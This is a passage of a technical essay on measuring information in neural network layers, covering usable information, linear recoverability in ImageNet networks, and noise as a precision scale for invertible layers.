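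I_V(T → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|T).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose two units each take the values +1 or −1 at random, and the label is their product. The units determine the label, so their Shannon information about it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A logistic regression on the two units can do no better than guess, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer contains a unit that computes the product, the usable information rises to 0.69 nats. Xu and colleagues make the same point with encrypted messages, which contain all the information in the plain text but are useless to a reader without the key.

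So V-information can increase with depth, which violates the data processing inequality. This fits the idea that layers make information easier to use. It is also another possible explanation for why the critic estimates on ResNet-50 rose from layer to layer, since a trained critic is a limited predictor.

The other advantage is an error bound, which Xu and colleagues prove for families of limited complexity. It typically shrinks like 1/√n, without the exponential dependence on width that arises when estimating Shannon information. However, the result depends on the choice of V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows this for comparisons between networks, where two representations can appear different with a rigid family of predictors and identical with a more flexible one.

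### Recoverability in nine image networks

In October 2026, Spiridonov and colleagues applied this idea to full-scale image networks. For each convolutional layer, they collected the small input patches its filters act on, computed the layer's output for each patch, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from that output. Recoverability is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder explains on held-out images, R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance).

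Xu and colleagues had already shown that R² is a form of V-information. If V consists of linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, the usable information equals R² multiplied by the total variance. Recoverability is therefore not Shannon information, and Spiridonov and colleagues don't present it as such. It also concerns each layer's own input rather than the original image, so it can rise with depth without contradiction.

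The measurements covered nine networks trained on ImageNet, with 40,000 patches per layer to fit the decoder and 8,000 to test it. In seven of the networks, recoverability fell from near 1.0 in the first layer whose filters span more than one pixel to 0.1–0.4 in the last such layer. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 ended higher, at 0.66 and 0.79.

Compression was a more consistent guide to recoverability than depth. Spiridonov and colleagues measure compression by counting the principal components that hold 98 per cent of the variance of a layer's input patches and dividing by the layer's number of output channels. Four ResNet50 layers of identical shape had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6 and recoverability of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38 respectively. Recoverability was highest in the layer with the much lower ratio.

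Across 13 networks, four of them trained on smaller datasets, training changed the average recoverability of a filter's input by between −0.10 and +0.04. Recoverability was lower for trained filters than for random ones in 10 of the networks. To find out why, the researchers copied single properties of the trained weights onto random ones. Copying the singular values lowered recoverability in all 13 networks, as did matching how often each unit is active. Copying the directions of the singular vectors raised it in 11. In ResNet50 these effects were −0.021, −0.022 and +0.035, while the net effect of training was only −0.003, so a net effect near zero can hide larger, opposing effects of changes in the weights.

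In layers that compress strongly, wider decoders kept recovering more information, so the published values for those layers are lower bounds. The linear decoder and the widest one gave the same sign for the difference between trained and random filters in 18 of 20 comparisons.

### When information and recoverability disagree

Spiridonov and colleagues checked their measure in two settings where the Shannon information can be computed exactly. One used 3 × 3 black-and-white patches, which take at most 512 values, with noise on the layer's output. The rank correlation between recoverability and information was 0.97 with the best possible decoder and 0.85 with a linear one. The linear decoder was least reliable in the comparison that matters most, between filters trained on a classification task and random ones, where recoverability and information agreed about which was better in only 68 per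 cent of pairs.

The other setting is the earlier Gaussian test on four ResNet18 layers. Trained filters carried less information than random ones in three of the layers (206 bits against 261 in one of them). In the other two of those three layers, the trained filters still reconstructed the patches better at low noise. Across all four layers and four noise levels, information and reconstruction quality ranked trained and random filters in opposite orders in 6 of 16 cases.

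Suppose an input has one strong direction with variance 100 and three weak ones with variance 1, and each unit encodes one direction with added noise of variance 0.01. A layer that encodes only the strong direction has 4.6 nats of mutual information with the input and recovers 97 per cent of its variance, while a layer that encodes only the three weak directions has 6.9 nats and recovers 3 per cent.

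R² and the covariance formula both measure the information a linear decoder can use, but they differ in what they assume about its errors. If the decoder family V fixes the size of the errors, we get R², which weights each direction by its variance. If V can also fit the covariance of the errors, we get the covariance formula, which equals the Shannon information for Gaussian data and gives equal weight to directions with the same signal-to-noise ratio, however small their variance. Which ranking is right depends on whether the low-variance directions matter for the task, which neither number measures.

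### Noise as a precision scale

Accounting for noise in the activations also answers the invertibility objection while keeping Shannon's definition. No real system reads activations to unlimited precision. If a layer has noise of size β, two activations much closer together than β are effectively the same, so a layer that squeezes activations that close together loses information even if it is invertible without the noise.

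For an invertible layer f with k units and small β, the loss has a formula:

I(X; f(X) + βZ) ≈ h(X) + E[ln |det J|] − (k/2) ln(2πeβ²).

The determinant of the Jacobian J is the factor by which the layer stretches or shrinks volumes. Halving every distance in a layer of 128 units lowers its differential entropy by 128 ln 2, or about 89 nats. On this view, binned and noisy estimates of clustering measure how finely the layer separates its inputs at a stated precision.

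That scale has to come from noise in the layer itself. Input noise alone doesn't provide it, because an invertible layer squeezes the noise along with the signal.

The difficulty is justifying a value of β for a real model. One way to approach this is through SipIt's guarantee that recovery succeeds as long as the error in each state is less than half the distance to the nearest state that another token would have produced. Nikolaou and colleagues tested recovery under the kind of error that deployed models have by rounding the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits. SipIt still recovered all 50 test prompts. The text can therefore still be recovered from the hidden states at the precision these models run at, so the objection still applies.

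A larger β chosen for convenience has different effects at different layers, because the distances between states change with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two last-token states among 100,000 prompts are 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through and 0.620 apart after the last layer. With β = 0.1 at every layer, an observer could not tell the closest pair apart after the first layer but would confuse the closest pair after the last layer only about one time in a thousand, so the measured information would appear to grow with depth.

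Information measured at a given precision scale also differs from usable information. Under noise of β = 0.1, the values of the two ±1 units whose product is the label stay easy to tell apart, so nearly all the Shannon information about the label survives, but a linear predictor can use none of it. Conversely, if a unit multiplies its input by one millionth, a noiseless linear decoder can recover the input by rescaling, but under the same noise the unit carries almost no information about its input.
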